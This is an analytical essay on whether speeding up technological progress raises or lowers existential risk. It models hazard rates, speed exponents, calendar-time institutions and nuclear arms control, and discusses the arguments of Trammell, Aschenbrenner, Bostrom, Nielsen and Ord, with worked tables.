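where k is a constant and ζ (zeta) is the speed exponent. At ζ = 0 speed has no effect on the hazard rate, which is pure state risk. At ζ = 1 doubling the speed doubles the hazard rate, as in Jones's models and in Gan's step hazard for AI.

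As in the last section, the risk of a stretch of technology is the hazard rate times the length of the stretch, divided by speed:

risk of the stretch = k × length × speed^(ζ − 1).

Doubling the speed multiplies this by 2^(ζ − 1). The table applies the formula to a stretch that society had an 81.9 percent chance of surviving at the old speed (X = 0.2).

| Speed exponent ζ | Hazard rate at double speed | Risk of the stretch | Chance of surviving it |
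|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | × 0.5 | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | 86.8% |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 | 81.9% |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 | 75.4% |
| 2 | × 4 | × 2 | 67.0% |

The speed-up makes each year more dangerous at any exponent above 0, so a rise in yearly danger is no argument against it. A critic has to show that doubling the speed would more than double the yearly danger.

Faster progress might raise the total risk because researchers have less chance to learn from one experiment before starting the next. Suppose two experiments each carry a 1 percent risk, but a team that waits for the first result can halve the risk of the second. Running them one after the other carries a total risk of about 1.5 percent, compared with about 2 percent for running them together. Doing both in the time of one therefore raises the total risk by a third, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.4.

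Failures may also interact. An engineered microbe might be harmless by itself but dangerous when combined with another new technology that nobody had tested with it. Ten simultaneous projects form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so if the danger comes from pairs, doubling the number of projects roughly quadruples the hazard rate, which makes the exponent about 2.

Competition complicates this. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their effort between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of doom once AGI arrives changes sign at a cutoff. The extra resources therefore make the step safer in some conditions and more dangerous in others, and a single exponent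 could not describe both effects.

Shared safeguards work in favor of speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater to catch pandemics early, which lowers the risk from biological experiments by the same proportion however many are under way. Suppose that society can halve the risk from whatever experiments are running by giving up half its consumption for that period. If two experiments happen in turn, it makes the sacrifice twice. If they happen together, it makes it once, so it can afford stronger protection for the same total cost. Safety equipment that every laboratory needs for itself offers no such saving. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their formula overemphasizes this advantage of speed. (Within the model, a government that chooses safety spending well can move the threshold for ζ above 1, a result that belongs with the question of whether danger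 falls as technology advances.)

They don't estimate ζ, and it is hard to see how anyone could for catastrophes that have never happened. ζ probably also varies with field and speed. A regulator who carefully reviews ten experiments a year might review twelve just as well but do a terrible job with a hundred.

### The speed that minimizes total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the 2024 version that, under this formula, complete stagnation is the safest path whenever ζ is above zero. This seems to contradict their later claim that the safest growth rate is positive. The results differ because speed multiplies everything else in this formula, so the hazard rate is zero at zero speed, however many warheads exist.

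Under the formula, moving very slowly is also much worse than stopping if ζ is below 1. At ζ = 0.5, a society that cuts its speed to a hundredth lowers its hazard rate to a tenth but takes a hundred times as long over each stretch of progress, so the risk of the stretch is ten times higher. If the society had stopped before the stretch began, that risk would have been zero.

A more realistic hazard rate has a part that remains when research stops. Suppose the yearly hazard rate is

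h + c × g²,

where g is the growth rate of technology, h is 0.1 percent a year and c is 10. The first part is state risk, and the second is step risk with an exponent of 2. Dividing by g gives the risk per unit of progress:

h/g + c × g.

A unit of progress here multiplies the technology level by e, or about 2.7, which takes a century at 1 percent growth.

| Growth per year | Hazard rate per year | State risk per unit | Step risk per unit | Total (X) |
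|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.101% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.5% | 0.125% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 4% | 1.7% | 0.025 | 0.40 | 0.425 |

The total is lowest at 1 percent growth and 25 percent higher at either 2 or 0.5 percent. Each year is safer at 0.5 percent growth than at 1 percent, but a society needs twice as many years to make the same progress. The curve is fairly flat near the minimum, so a moderate mistake about the best speed adds little risk, but growth of 0.1 percent is about five times as dangerous as growth of 1 percent.

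This pattern underlies Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later finding that the safest speed is above zero but may have an upper limit. In the passage 2PM quotes, the limit arises if the hazard rate is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, which means each additional experiment per year adds more danger than the one before. Without a condition like this, state risk always makes going faster safer, so there is no upper limit.

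2PM, a business newsletter, draws the stronger conclusion from the paper that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions, and that the way to deal with risk is to outrun it. The quoted passage gives no reason to think the conditions are narrow. In the example above, a society growing at 2 percent would lower its risk per unit of progress by a fifth if it slowed to 1 percent.

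The safest growth rate in the example is the square root of h/c, so whether it "may easily be high", as Trammell and Aschenbrenner say of theirs, depends on two numbers that nobody knows well. But it isn't necessary to know both to judge whether the present speed is too high. At the safest speed in the table, state risk and step risk are equal. The same calculation for any exponent above 1 gives a general rule:

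**progress is faster than the safest speed if steps account for more than 1/ζ of the current hazard rate.**

The limit is a half for an exponent of 2 and two thirds for an exponent of 1.5. If the exponent is 1 or less and some state risk exists, no speed is too high.

If all research stopped tomorrow, some of today's hazard would remain. Under the rule, someone who thinks stopping would remove a fifth of the hazard, because the rest comes from things like existing nuclear arsenals, should favor slowing down for the sake of survival only if ζ is above 5, which seems very high. For the commenter who expects the hazard rate to fall almost to zero, ζ needs to be only a little above 1. Hardly anyone denies that haste is dangerous, so the disagreement is mainly about how much of the danger would remain if nobody invented anything new.

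The answer may change with the technology level. Existing weapons could account for most of the hazard today, and the first runs of some new kind of AI could account for most of it in a few years. The safest policy would then be to move quickly now and slow down at the dangerous step.

### Risk per century or risk per transition

Believers in step risk sometimes object to quoting risks per century. In one online debate about the time of perils, a participant compares humanity to sailors who have to put up a sail, which is dangerous, but who are safe once they finish. Suppose the job carries a 50 percent risk, nothing else is dangerous, and nobody has any idea when the attempt will come. A standard rule for events with almost no track record might give a one in three chance that it comes in the next century. The risk is then about 17 percent for that century and about 0.01 percent for the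 century a hundred centuries later.

These figures are consistent with one another, and the risks of all the centuries add up to 50 percent. But a person who reads only the list of centuries sees danger that fades very gradually and cannot name a date when it ends, although the forecaster is certain that it ends abruptly. Asking the forecaster for the risk per transition gets the whole view in one number.

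The other side of the debate replies that the danger can remain after a transition. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition, and it left a risk that has risen and fallen with geopolitics ever since. Society has always been passing from one state to another, so someone who expects the next transition to end in safety needs to explain why it differs from the earlier ones.

The first participant accepts this about nuclear weapons but thinks that most of the risk from AI comes from the transition. The two agree that a very long future requires the risk to become very low eventually. They still disagree about whether it will, and counting risk by transition cannot settle that.

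In the sailing image, a single transition can involve both kinds of danger. While the sailors are putting up the sail, a freak wave may wash one of them overboard, which is more likely the longer they spend on deck. A sailor may also slip, which is more likely in a hurry. So even someone who counts only the risk from transitions has to ask how long each one should take.

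## The view that some protection needs calendar time

In the basic model, protections depend on the level of technology, so faster progress brings forward vaccines as well as engineered pathogens. But treaties, regulatory experience and trust between governments may take decades to build whatever the state of technology. If so, faster progress brings the dangers sooner without bringing these protections sooner.

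The mathematician John von Neumann raised this worry in a 1955 essay, quoted in Nielsen (2024), *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* He attributed the crisis of the time to the speed of progress. He argued that people had absorbed faster progress in the past by spreading their activities over a larger area, but the newest technologies already affected the whole earth. He asked whether humanity could adjust "with the necessary speed".

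Some adjustments are plainly slow. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, considered a broad consensus among states hard and time-consuming to reach, and often impossible. Knowledge can be slow too. Nielsen points out that science depends on facts that people have to observe, some of them over long periods, and expects that even AI far beyond human ability would not clear away every such bottleneck. (The same bottlenecks would hold up some of the dangerous research as well.)

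Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a thought experiment in which the discoveries made from 1925 to 2025 all happen within a single decade. At that pace, the world would go from the first atomic bomb to the arsenals of 1985 within one four-year presidential term.

The view already shapes proposals about AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligent AI until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models safety knowledge as growing at a constant rate in calendar time when the share of effort spent on it stays fixed.

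### A hazard with two clocks

Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply a counterexample to their own result. They let the hazard rate depend on the technology level A and on a second variable, x, which stands for policies and tools that make the world safer as time passes, regardless of A:

hazard rate = A × x, where x = (1 + t)^(−2).

More advanced technology is always more dangerous here, and all the safety comes from the passage of time. If technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k − 2). Adding it up over all future time gives

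X = 1/(1 − k) for k below 1, and an infinite X from k = 1 upwards.

| k | Technology level at t = 3 | Hazard rate at t = 3 | X | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.06 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.13 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 0.22 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | infinite | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 1 | infinite | 0 |

The hazard rate starts at 1 per unit of time, which is implausibly high if the unit is a year. Multiplying the formula by a constant below 1 would fix that. With a constant of 0.1, the chance of survival is 81.9 percent at k = 0.5 and 36.8 percent at k = 0.9, but it is still zero when k is 1 or more.

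The faster society spends less time at each technology level, as in the basic model, but it reaches each level with less protection in place. At k = 0.5, society reaches level 4 at t = 15, when protection has cut the hazard to 1/256 of what it would otherwise be. At k = 1, it reaches that level at t = 3, when protection has cut the hazard only to 1/16. The faster society passes through level 4 eight times as fast but at sixteen times the hazard rate, so it faces twice as much risk there.

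### When protection also responds to technology

A protection that ignores technology completely is an extreme case. Better sensors help inspectors, and better biology helps vaccine makers. A small change to the example allows for this:

x = A^(−m) × (1 + t)^(−2).

The number m measures how strongly protection responds to technology. When A doubles, the underlying danger doubles, and protection divides the hazard by 2^m. Putting this into the formula gives

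X = 1/(1 − k(1 − m)), as long as k(1 − m) is below 1.

The table shows the chance of surviving for ever at three speeds of progress.

| m | k = 0.5 | k = 0.9 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 26.4% | 16.2% | 0 |
| 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 1.5 | 44.9% | 50.2% | 60.7% |
| 2 | 51.3% | 59.1% | 71.7% |

Acceleration raises the risk if m is below 1, makes no difference if m is 1, and lowers the risk if m is above 1. Two people could therefore agree that treaties take time and that technology helps with safety, but disagree about whether acceleration raises or lowers the risk, because one thinks m is 0.8 and the other thinks it is 1.2. Examples of technology making people safer only show that m is above zero.

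The example makes calendar-time protection look more effective than it would under economists' usual assumption that technology grows by a steady percentage a year. Such growth eventually outpaces any fixed power of time. If technology grows by 2 percent a year and m is 0.5, survival is possible only if calendar-time protection cuts the remaining hazard by more than 1 percent a year, forever. It is hard to believe that diplomacy could sustain such cuts for ten thousand years. Anyone who hopes for a very long future with steady growth should probably also hope that m eventually reaches 1.

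But m could be low now and high later, so that danger first rises with technology and then falls. The three-stage society from earlier faces a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year for 50 years, 0.5 percent for 40 years and 0.05 percent for 100 years, and is then safe. Suppose its institutions also mature, cutting the hazard at every technology level by 1 percent a year regardless of the speed of progress.

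| | Chance of survival without maturing institutions | With maturing institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 74.1% | 85.9% |
| Double speed through the first stage | 76.0% | 84.6% |
| Double speed through the second stage | 81.9% | 89.6% |

Hurrying through the mild first stage now does harm, because society enters the dangerous second stage with 25 fewer years of institution-building. An improvement of just under half a percent a year is enough to cancel the benefit of hurrying. Speeding through the second stage still helps a great deal, so this society does best to take its time before the dangerous period and then get through it quickly. A society worried about haste in one dangerous experiment would do the reverse.

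The same reasoning gives a test for whether to wait. If institutions cut all future hazard by a steady percentage each year, then a short wait at the present technology level lowers total risk when

yearly improvement × cumulative risk still ahead > present hazard rate.

For the three-stage society at the start, this is 1 percent × 0.152, or 0.152 percent, which exceeds the present hazard of 0.1 percent, so waiting lowers total risk. It would not do so in the second stage, where the hazard rate is higher and less risk remains ahead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a similar trade-off in AI research, where a slower pace gives safety knowledge more months to grow but also adds months of state risk.

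### What starts the clock

In these examples, protection depends on the date. Often, though, nobody starts working on a protection until the danger appears. For example, regulators could not have gained experience with nuclear reactors before reactors existed.

Suppose society needs twenty years to learn to handle each dangerous invention, starting on the day it arrives, and the invention carries a hazard of 0.05 percent a year during those years. Each invention then adds 0.01 to X. Twenty of them add 0.2, which leaves an 81.9 percent chance of survival whether they arrive over two centuries or over one. A fixed learning period therefore has the same effect as a step risk with a speed exponent of 1.

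Faster progress does harm if it lengthens the learning period. When the pace rises from one invention per decade to two, the number of unfamiliar technologies that diplomats and inspectors handle at once rises from two to four. If the extra work lengthens the learning period from twenty years to thirty, X rises to 0.3 and the chance of survival falls to 74.1 percent.

An advocate of slowing down who cites the years a treaty took as evidence against acceleration must also show either that an earlier invention would not have brought an earlier treaty, or that the negotiators would have been too busy with other matters.

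### The nuclear record

Nuclear weapons offer the best available test because the basic technology has existed for so long. The United States built an atomic bomb in 1945 and tested a thermonuclear device in 1952. If the danger depended only on what technology exists, it should not have changed much with politics since then.

According to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated count by the Federation of American Scientists, the world's inventory of nuclear warheads fell by 83 percent, from about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026, even though the technology to build them still existed. Most of the fall came in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended, although officials often credit recent arms control agreements.

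A falling warhead count is only weak evidence of a falling hazard rate. The Cuban missile crisis, which many historians regard as the closest the world has come to nuclear war, happened in 1962, long before the number of warheads peaked. Fewer warheads may make a war less likely to end civilization without making the war itself less likely. The technology also changed. Kristensen and colleagues warn against comparing today's numbers with those of the 1950s, because today's forces are vastly more capable. Even so, a model in which the hazard rate depends only on technology must leave out most of what people ordinarily mean when they say that nuclear danger has risen or fallen.

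The history of nuclear arms control fits the calendar-time view's claim that protection develops slowly fairly well. In 1972, 27 years after the first bomb, the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, the first in a series of agreements to limit their arsenals. The world's nuclear stockpile kept growing for another 14 years.

It fits much less well with the idea that protection keeps improving once it has begun. New START, the last treaty in the series, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). The two largest arsenals are now under no binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years.

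Negotiators cannot quickly replace the lapsed treaty, even if leaders agree that nuclear risks should be reduced. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, quotes the Kremlin's spokesman as saying that talks on a successor will take a long time. According to Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks.

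Meanwhile, the number of usable warheads, which excludes those awaiting dismantlement, rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row and now stands at about 9,745, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), in which its director blames growing nuclear danger on a combination of advances in weapon technology, the breakdown of arms control and geopolitical tension. It is also uncertain how far states are building AI into the systems that command nuclear forces, according to a SIPRI chapter. Because all of this is happening at once, nobody can say how much of the recent change came from politics alone.

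A case for slowing technology requires that time reliably brings protection, which is a stronger claim than that protection takes time. If relations between nuclear powers swing between good decades and bad ones, with no long-run trend, then waiting adds more decades of both kinds, and the risk at each technology level grows with the time spent there, as in the basic model. The fall since 1986 suggests there may be some trend. But a protection that took decades to build and then broke down between 2020 and 2026 does not fit (1 + t)^(−2) well.

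Technology also helped to produce the treaties. The governments that signed SALT I could count each other's missile silos with reconnaissance satellites, which they could not have done in 1950. Progress in arms control therefore can't have depended on calendar time alone, and m for nuclear weapons is presumably above zero.

### The reply that progress speeds protection too

Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer their own counterexample by arguing that society sets x rather than letting it change with time alone. Governments choose how much safety to buy in light of the technology around them. In the newer version of the paper, they name two ways for progress to lower risk indirectly: it speeds up technological solutions, and it makes society richer and so willing to pay more for safety. They do not conclude that governments should leave risky technologies unregulated, and part of their case for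 faster progress is that it brings strict regulation sooner.

In the long run of their simulated example, each 1 percent rise in the technology level adds 1 percent to the hazard rate, and the government's best response lowers it by about 1.2 percent. So m is about 1.2, and acceleration lowers total risk, though the margin is small.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the government chooses the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that slowing technology can lower cumulative risk only if there is "a policy failure severe and lasting enough" to outweigh this benefit. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments respond to existential risk far less than they should, even by ordinary cost-benefit standards. The model also assumes that the government changes its policy the moment technology changes, which leaves out the delay that worries people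 who think institutions are slow.

It is possible to put the slowness back in. Suppose that the government follows the same rule but always L years late, so that its safety policy suits the technology of L years ago. If technology grows at a rate g, the delay multiplies the hazard rate by e^(1.2 × g × L). Time spent on each stretch of technology is proportional to 1/g, so the risk of a stretch is proportional to

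e^(1.2 × g × L) / g,

which is lowest when g = 1/(1.2 × L).

| Delay in policy | Growth rate with the lowest total risk |
|---|---|
| 4 years | 21% a year |
| 10 years | 8.3% a year |
| 20 years | 4.2% a year |
| 40 years | 2.1% a year |

At 2 percent growth, the rate in the simulation, slightly faster growth lowers total risk unless policy lags by more than about 42 years. Most regulation comes sooner than that, although the world's nuclear stockpile kept growing for 41 years after the first bomb. These figures make the reply fairly strong for technological progress at its usual speed.

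It is much weaker for a large acceleration. If a century of progress took a decade, 2 percent growth would become 20 percent, and a delay of just over four years would be enough to make further acceleration harmful. Many governments take longer than that to pass and enforce a major law. The delay might shrink as AI helps officials draft rules and check compliance, but elections, court cases and negotiations between rivals would probably not speed up tenfold.

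These numbers depend on the value 1.2, which comes from parameter values that Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose partly to make their graph clear. Policy can also fail in ways other than delay. If a government never responds, for example, m is whatever technology achieves by itself.

### Choosing the order of inventions

Someone unsure about m might prefer to raise it. This is roughly the aim of differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002 as a policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

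The proposal starts from the limits of bans. Bostrom thought it probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least while the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could cause an existential catastrophe. Still, governments that can't stop a technology permanently may be able to influence when it arrives and which technologies arrive before it.

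The order in which technologies arrive matters most where a danger spreads irreversibly. Bostrom's main example is nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. He wanted defenses in place before many independent powers could obtain the means of attack. In biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. Nielsen's example is an effective missile shield, which has very different effects depending on whether it comes before or after many countries deploy long-range missiles.

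On this view, unlike the pure step view, a delay can be worthwhile even if the dangerous technology eventually arrives. For example, a thirty-year ban succeeds if a vaccine or a detection network becomes ready during that time.

It is hard to tell which work is protective. Von Neumann thought useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate "the lions from the lambs". Nielsen mentions researchers who accidentally made mousepox, a virus of mice, far more lethal. Later work made the virus lethal to nearly all infected mice, even vaccinated ones, and raised the concern that someone could do the same to smallpox.

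A missile shield, even if it looks purely defensive, gives a rival a reason to build more missiles if the rival fears that its own won't get through. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such shields by treaty in 1972 for roughly this reason. The American government is now planning a new one, Golden Dome, which SIPRI says will cost an estimated $1.2 trillion.

Bostrom's own judgments show how hard the sorting is. In 2002, he listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting, since humanity would have to face its dangers eventually and it could help with all the other dangers. By 2014, he was wary of faster progress in computer hardware, partly because it could let people build machine intelligence with less understanding of how it works. *Superintelligence 27* summarizes a related problem with brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software. Emulation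 might be a safer route than building AI from scratch, but trying to develop it might first produce AI loosely modeled on the brain, which could be worse than either.

Some technologies can still be sorted. Protective gear and disease sensors are hard to turn into weapons, while research on a vaccine may require people to grow and study the pathogen. A funder could support only work that is clearly protective. But that policy would leave out much of technology, including most of the general-purpose research that people have in mind when they argue about the speed of progress. Bostrom called developments that help attack and defense equally "neutral" from a security perspective. He made an exception for those that strengthen responsible countries, though rivals tend to dispute which countries are responsible.

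For some dangers, there may be no good order in which to develop technologies. Nielsen uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a simple and cheap procedure that would let a small group do catastrophic damage, and calls a recipe dominant if it is extremely hard to defend against whatever other technologies exist. An easy way to make a large black hole on the earth's surface would be a dominant recipe, though Nielsen finds this implausible and worries more about self-replicating machines. The only protection against a dominant recipe may be to suppress the branches of science that lead to it, which would require the kind of watertight ban that Bostrom thought so difficult.

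## The view that progress may bring humanity's end forward

If someone will eventually discover a dominant recipe for ruin, humanity can make only a limited amount of progress before its end, and faster progress brings that end sooner. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Ord uses this possibility to challenge the usual economic case for progress, which holds that because life has tended to get better, bringing everything forward makes people better off.

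### A year gained or a year lost

Ord imagines a burst of progress that puts science, technology, the economy, culture and moral norms permanently a year ahead of where they would have been. On a graph of quality of life over time, this shifts the whole future curve one year to the left. If the curve rose for ever, the shift would be an improvement. But humanity will end one day, so the value of the shift depends on how it affects when that end comes.

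Ord calls humanity's end exogenous if progress doesn't change its date, and endogenous if advancing progress by a year also brings the end a year sooner. Suppose humanity has five years left, and quality of life is 1 this year and rises by 1 each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| A year ahead, fixed end | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
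| A year ahead, end tied to progress | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | 14 |

If the date of humanity's end is fixed, faster progress replaces a year at quality 1 with a year at quality 6, but if progress also brings the end forward by a year, humanity just loses the year at quality 1. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps improving, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

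People living through the scenario in the third row would probably approve of it, since four years out of five are better than they would have been. But the gains add up to only 4, the rise in quality between the first year and the last, while the early end removes the whole of the last year, which is worth 5. The loss always exceeds the gain by today's quality of life, however steeply things improve in between.

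Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, a chapter for a collection on longtermism, proves this for a curve of any shape. For a short advance, the change in total value is approximately

(final quality − today's quality) × length of the advance, if the end is fixed, and

−today's quality × length of the advance, if the end is tied to progress.

Neither formula includes the length of humanity's future, so the loss is the same whether a civilization has a thousand years left or a billion.

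If progress brings humanity's end forward, advancing it is bad only if the present has positive value overall. One reader of Ord's essay believes that the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs the good in human lives, and that progress will eventually end factory farming, so this reader would be glad to skip the present period. Ord accepted the logic but noted that it is very different from the usual case for progress.

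A permanent speed-up has larger effects because they accumulate. If progress runs 1 percent faster forever and humanity's end is tied to it, a future of 10,000 years loses about 99 years of average quality. The philosopher William MacAskill, commenting on Ord's chapter, doubts that anyone could cause a permanent speed-up. He expects the value of civilization to reach a plateau or a hard limit on its growth, such as the pace at which people can settle other stars, so an apparent speed-up would turn out to be only an advance. He also points out that if what matters is a fixed stock of resources rather than a flow of good years, a permanent speed-up leaves the total value unchanged, even if the end is tied to progress.

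### Which endings are tied to progress

In the Forethought essay, Ord counts the sun burning out, supervolcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts among the fixed endings. The endings tied to progress include a build-up of bureaucracy or decadence, running out of resources too early, and human-made catastrophes such as nuclear war. He takes no position on which class is more likely. He says he is not arguing that progress is bad, and he does not deny that it may be better than stasis.

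The second class looks too broad, because it includes human-made dangers that progress does not bring closer. Bureaucracy, for example, might build up over the years whatever happens to technology. Or suppose that nuclear arsenals carry a constant hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year. As long as humanity still exists, it can expect another 1,000 years, and a ten-year leap in progress would not change that. In this example, a human-made war eventually ends civilization, but progress does not make it come sooner. Progress can bring the end forward only if the danger arises at a later stage of technological development.

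Someone unsure about the ending can combine the two formulas. An advance is then worth having, on average, if

the chance of a fixed end > today's quality ÷ final quality.

If humanity's final years will be ten times as good as the present, advancing progress by a year is worthwhile in expectation when the chance that it won't bring humanity's end forward is more than 10 percent. The possible loss is at most a year of life as it is now, while the possible gain grows with how good life may become.

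*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a reply to Ord, similarly argues that people should act as if an outside event will end civilization at a fixed time, whatever the pace of progress. A civilization that lasts until then has probably spread across space, governed itself well and had time to reflect, so worlds with fixed endings should contain more value than worlds where progress brings the end forward. In the reply's own example, slowing down would be better if endings tied to progress were 15 times as likely as fixed endings and worlds with fixed endings were only 10 times as valuable as the others.

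Part of this bet fails because a long future adds nothing to the value of a one-year advance, since only the quality of the final years enters the formula. Spreading to many planets does help, provided that "quality" means the total welfare of everyone alive rather than average welfare. A more serious difficulty, conceded in the reply, is that rushing may itself make an ending of the second kind more likely, whereas the inequality above treats the chance of each ending as fixed.

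### Objections to the argument

One commenter's first reservation in *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, a discussion on the Progress Forum website, was that Ord gives future welfare the same weight as present welfare. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a year lost a thousand years from now counts for about a 20,000th of a year lost today, so the improvements before then easily outweigh it. Ord replies that the case for progress would then depend on impatience and would amount to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today", though most people who praise progress mean something better than that.

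Another objection is that the effects of anything done today fade within a few centuries, so it is hard to believe that a small benefit would last for ages and then become an enormous loss. Ord replied that the quality of life in the year 3000 depends on how far civilization has progressed by then, not on the date. A second reader added that the argument doesn't need a disaster at a fixed date. If the chance of extinction depends only on the stage of progress, a society that jumps ahead loses whatever good it would have had in the period it skips, which is in the near future.

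If the lead does fade, though, Ord's own mathematics favors progress. Ord shows that an advance which lasts only until some earlier date is worth the rise in quality between now and that date, times the length of the advance. The end of humanity stays where it was, so it no longer matters which kind of end it is. (This leaves out risk, which a boom followed by a slump can either raise or lower.)

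Another fair objection is that nobody can advance science, manners and morals together by a year. Ord responds that if advancing everything would be bad and advancing some things would be good, then advancing only the rest must be worse than advancing everything. He suspects that the good things may be moral and institutional progress, and that the rest may include science, technology and economic growth.

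### Two curves that can slide

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that an advance makes humanity's lasting survival more likely, or at worst leaves its probability at zero. Ord finds that an advance can shorten humanity's lifespan. Both model an advance as bringing forward a future that depends on technology, but they shift different curves.

In Ord's second case, society reaches each stage of progress sooner, but its chance of surviving to that stage stays the same. If it had a 70 percent chance of reaching some level of technology in 2200, it now has a 70 percent chance of reaching it in 2199. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, the hazard rate at each level stays the same, so a society that skips a level avoids the danger there and is more likely to reach the next one. Ord's assumption suits step risk, since every dangerous step still has to happen, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner's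 suits state risk. A technology that is certain to kill everyone soon after its discovery is the limiting case of a step.

Ord acknowledges in the chapter that the value of an advance could become positive again if it avoids the risk in the years it skips, even though all later risk arrives sooner. He cites Aschenbrenner's earlier model as leading to similar conclusions.

The size of the escape can be compared directly with the size of the loss. For state risk, a leap of one year is worth taking if

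hazard rate × expected value of the whole future > value of one year now.

The left side is what society gains by avoiding a year of danger, and the right side is Ord's missing track. If every year is equally good, the condition holds when humanity's expected future is longer than 1 divided by the present hazard rate, or 1,000 years at a rate of 0.1 percent a year. Someone who gives humanity a 1 percent chance of lasting a million years, and otherwise expects an early end, puts its expected future at over 10,000 years. By that estimate, a one-year leap loses one year and gains about ten.

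Ord reckons that, for a future of a million years, advancing progress by one year with humanity's end date fixed is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the dangers of our time. But if those dangers are state risks with a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, the same advance improves the chance of survival by about one part in a thousand. Avoiding a year of danger is then about a thousand times as important as reaching the better years sooner. So whether the advance skips any risk matters more than whether the end is fixed.

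### Speed in a doomed world

Even where lasting survival is impossible, a leap can still change how long humanity lasts. A permanent hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year gives a life expectancy of 1,000 years, and a rate of 1 percent gives 100. Suppose society is at the first rate now and progress will eventually move it permanently to the second. If the change is 500 years away, humanity can expect about 454 more years. If it is 100 years away, humanity can expect about 186, and if it comes tomorrow, 100. Faster progress does harm here, even though all the danger is state risk, because it moves society sooner from a fairly safe state into a dangerous one that it never leaves.

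Trammell and Aschenbrenner find the same thing in the version of their model where a government buys safety. Much depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles above zero, and humanity's life expectancy is finite. If technology stagnated at a primitive level, the hazard rate could be arbitrarily low and life expectancy arbitrarily long. An acceleration can quickly cut that life expectancy to about 1 divided by the long-run hazard rate.

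Their simulation uses a γ of 1.5, which makes permanent survival possible. With γ at 0.5 and their other values unchanged, the formula gives a long-run hazard rate of 0.5 percent a year, or a life expectancy of 200 years. The simulation begins at a technology level meant to represent 1949, where the hazard rate is 0.024 percent a year, so a world that stayed at that level would have a life expectancy of about 4,200 years. Humanity eventually dies out in both cases, but few people would be indifferent between them.

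### What to count

Whether faster progress is good therefore depends partly on what one wants more of. The table shows the effect of a ten-year leap in four hypothetical worlds, each of which would reach a new level of technology in 100 years at its present pace. The last column measures value in years of life at today's quality.

| What lies ahead | Chance of lasting survival | Expected years | Total value |
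|---|---|---|---|
| No danger until the new level, then a certain end | no change | −10 | −10 |
| 0.1% a year until the new level, then 1% for ever | no change | −8.2 | −8.2 |
| The same, but life at the new level is 20 times as good | no change | −8.2 | +9.1 |
| 0.1% a year until the new level, then safety until a fixed end a million years from now | +0.9 points | +9,100 | +9,100 |

The first row is Ord's second case, and better living conditions later on would not change its last column. In the third row, all three measures give different results. The leap does not affect lasting survival and shortens humanity's expected life, but it raises total value because humanity escapes some danger on the way to a short period of very good life. Total value rises only if life at the new level is more than ten times as good as today.

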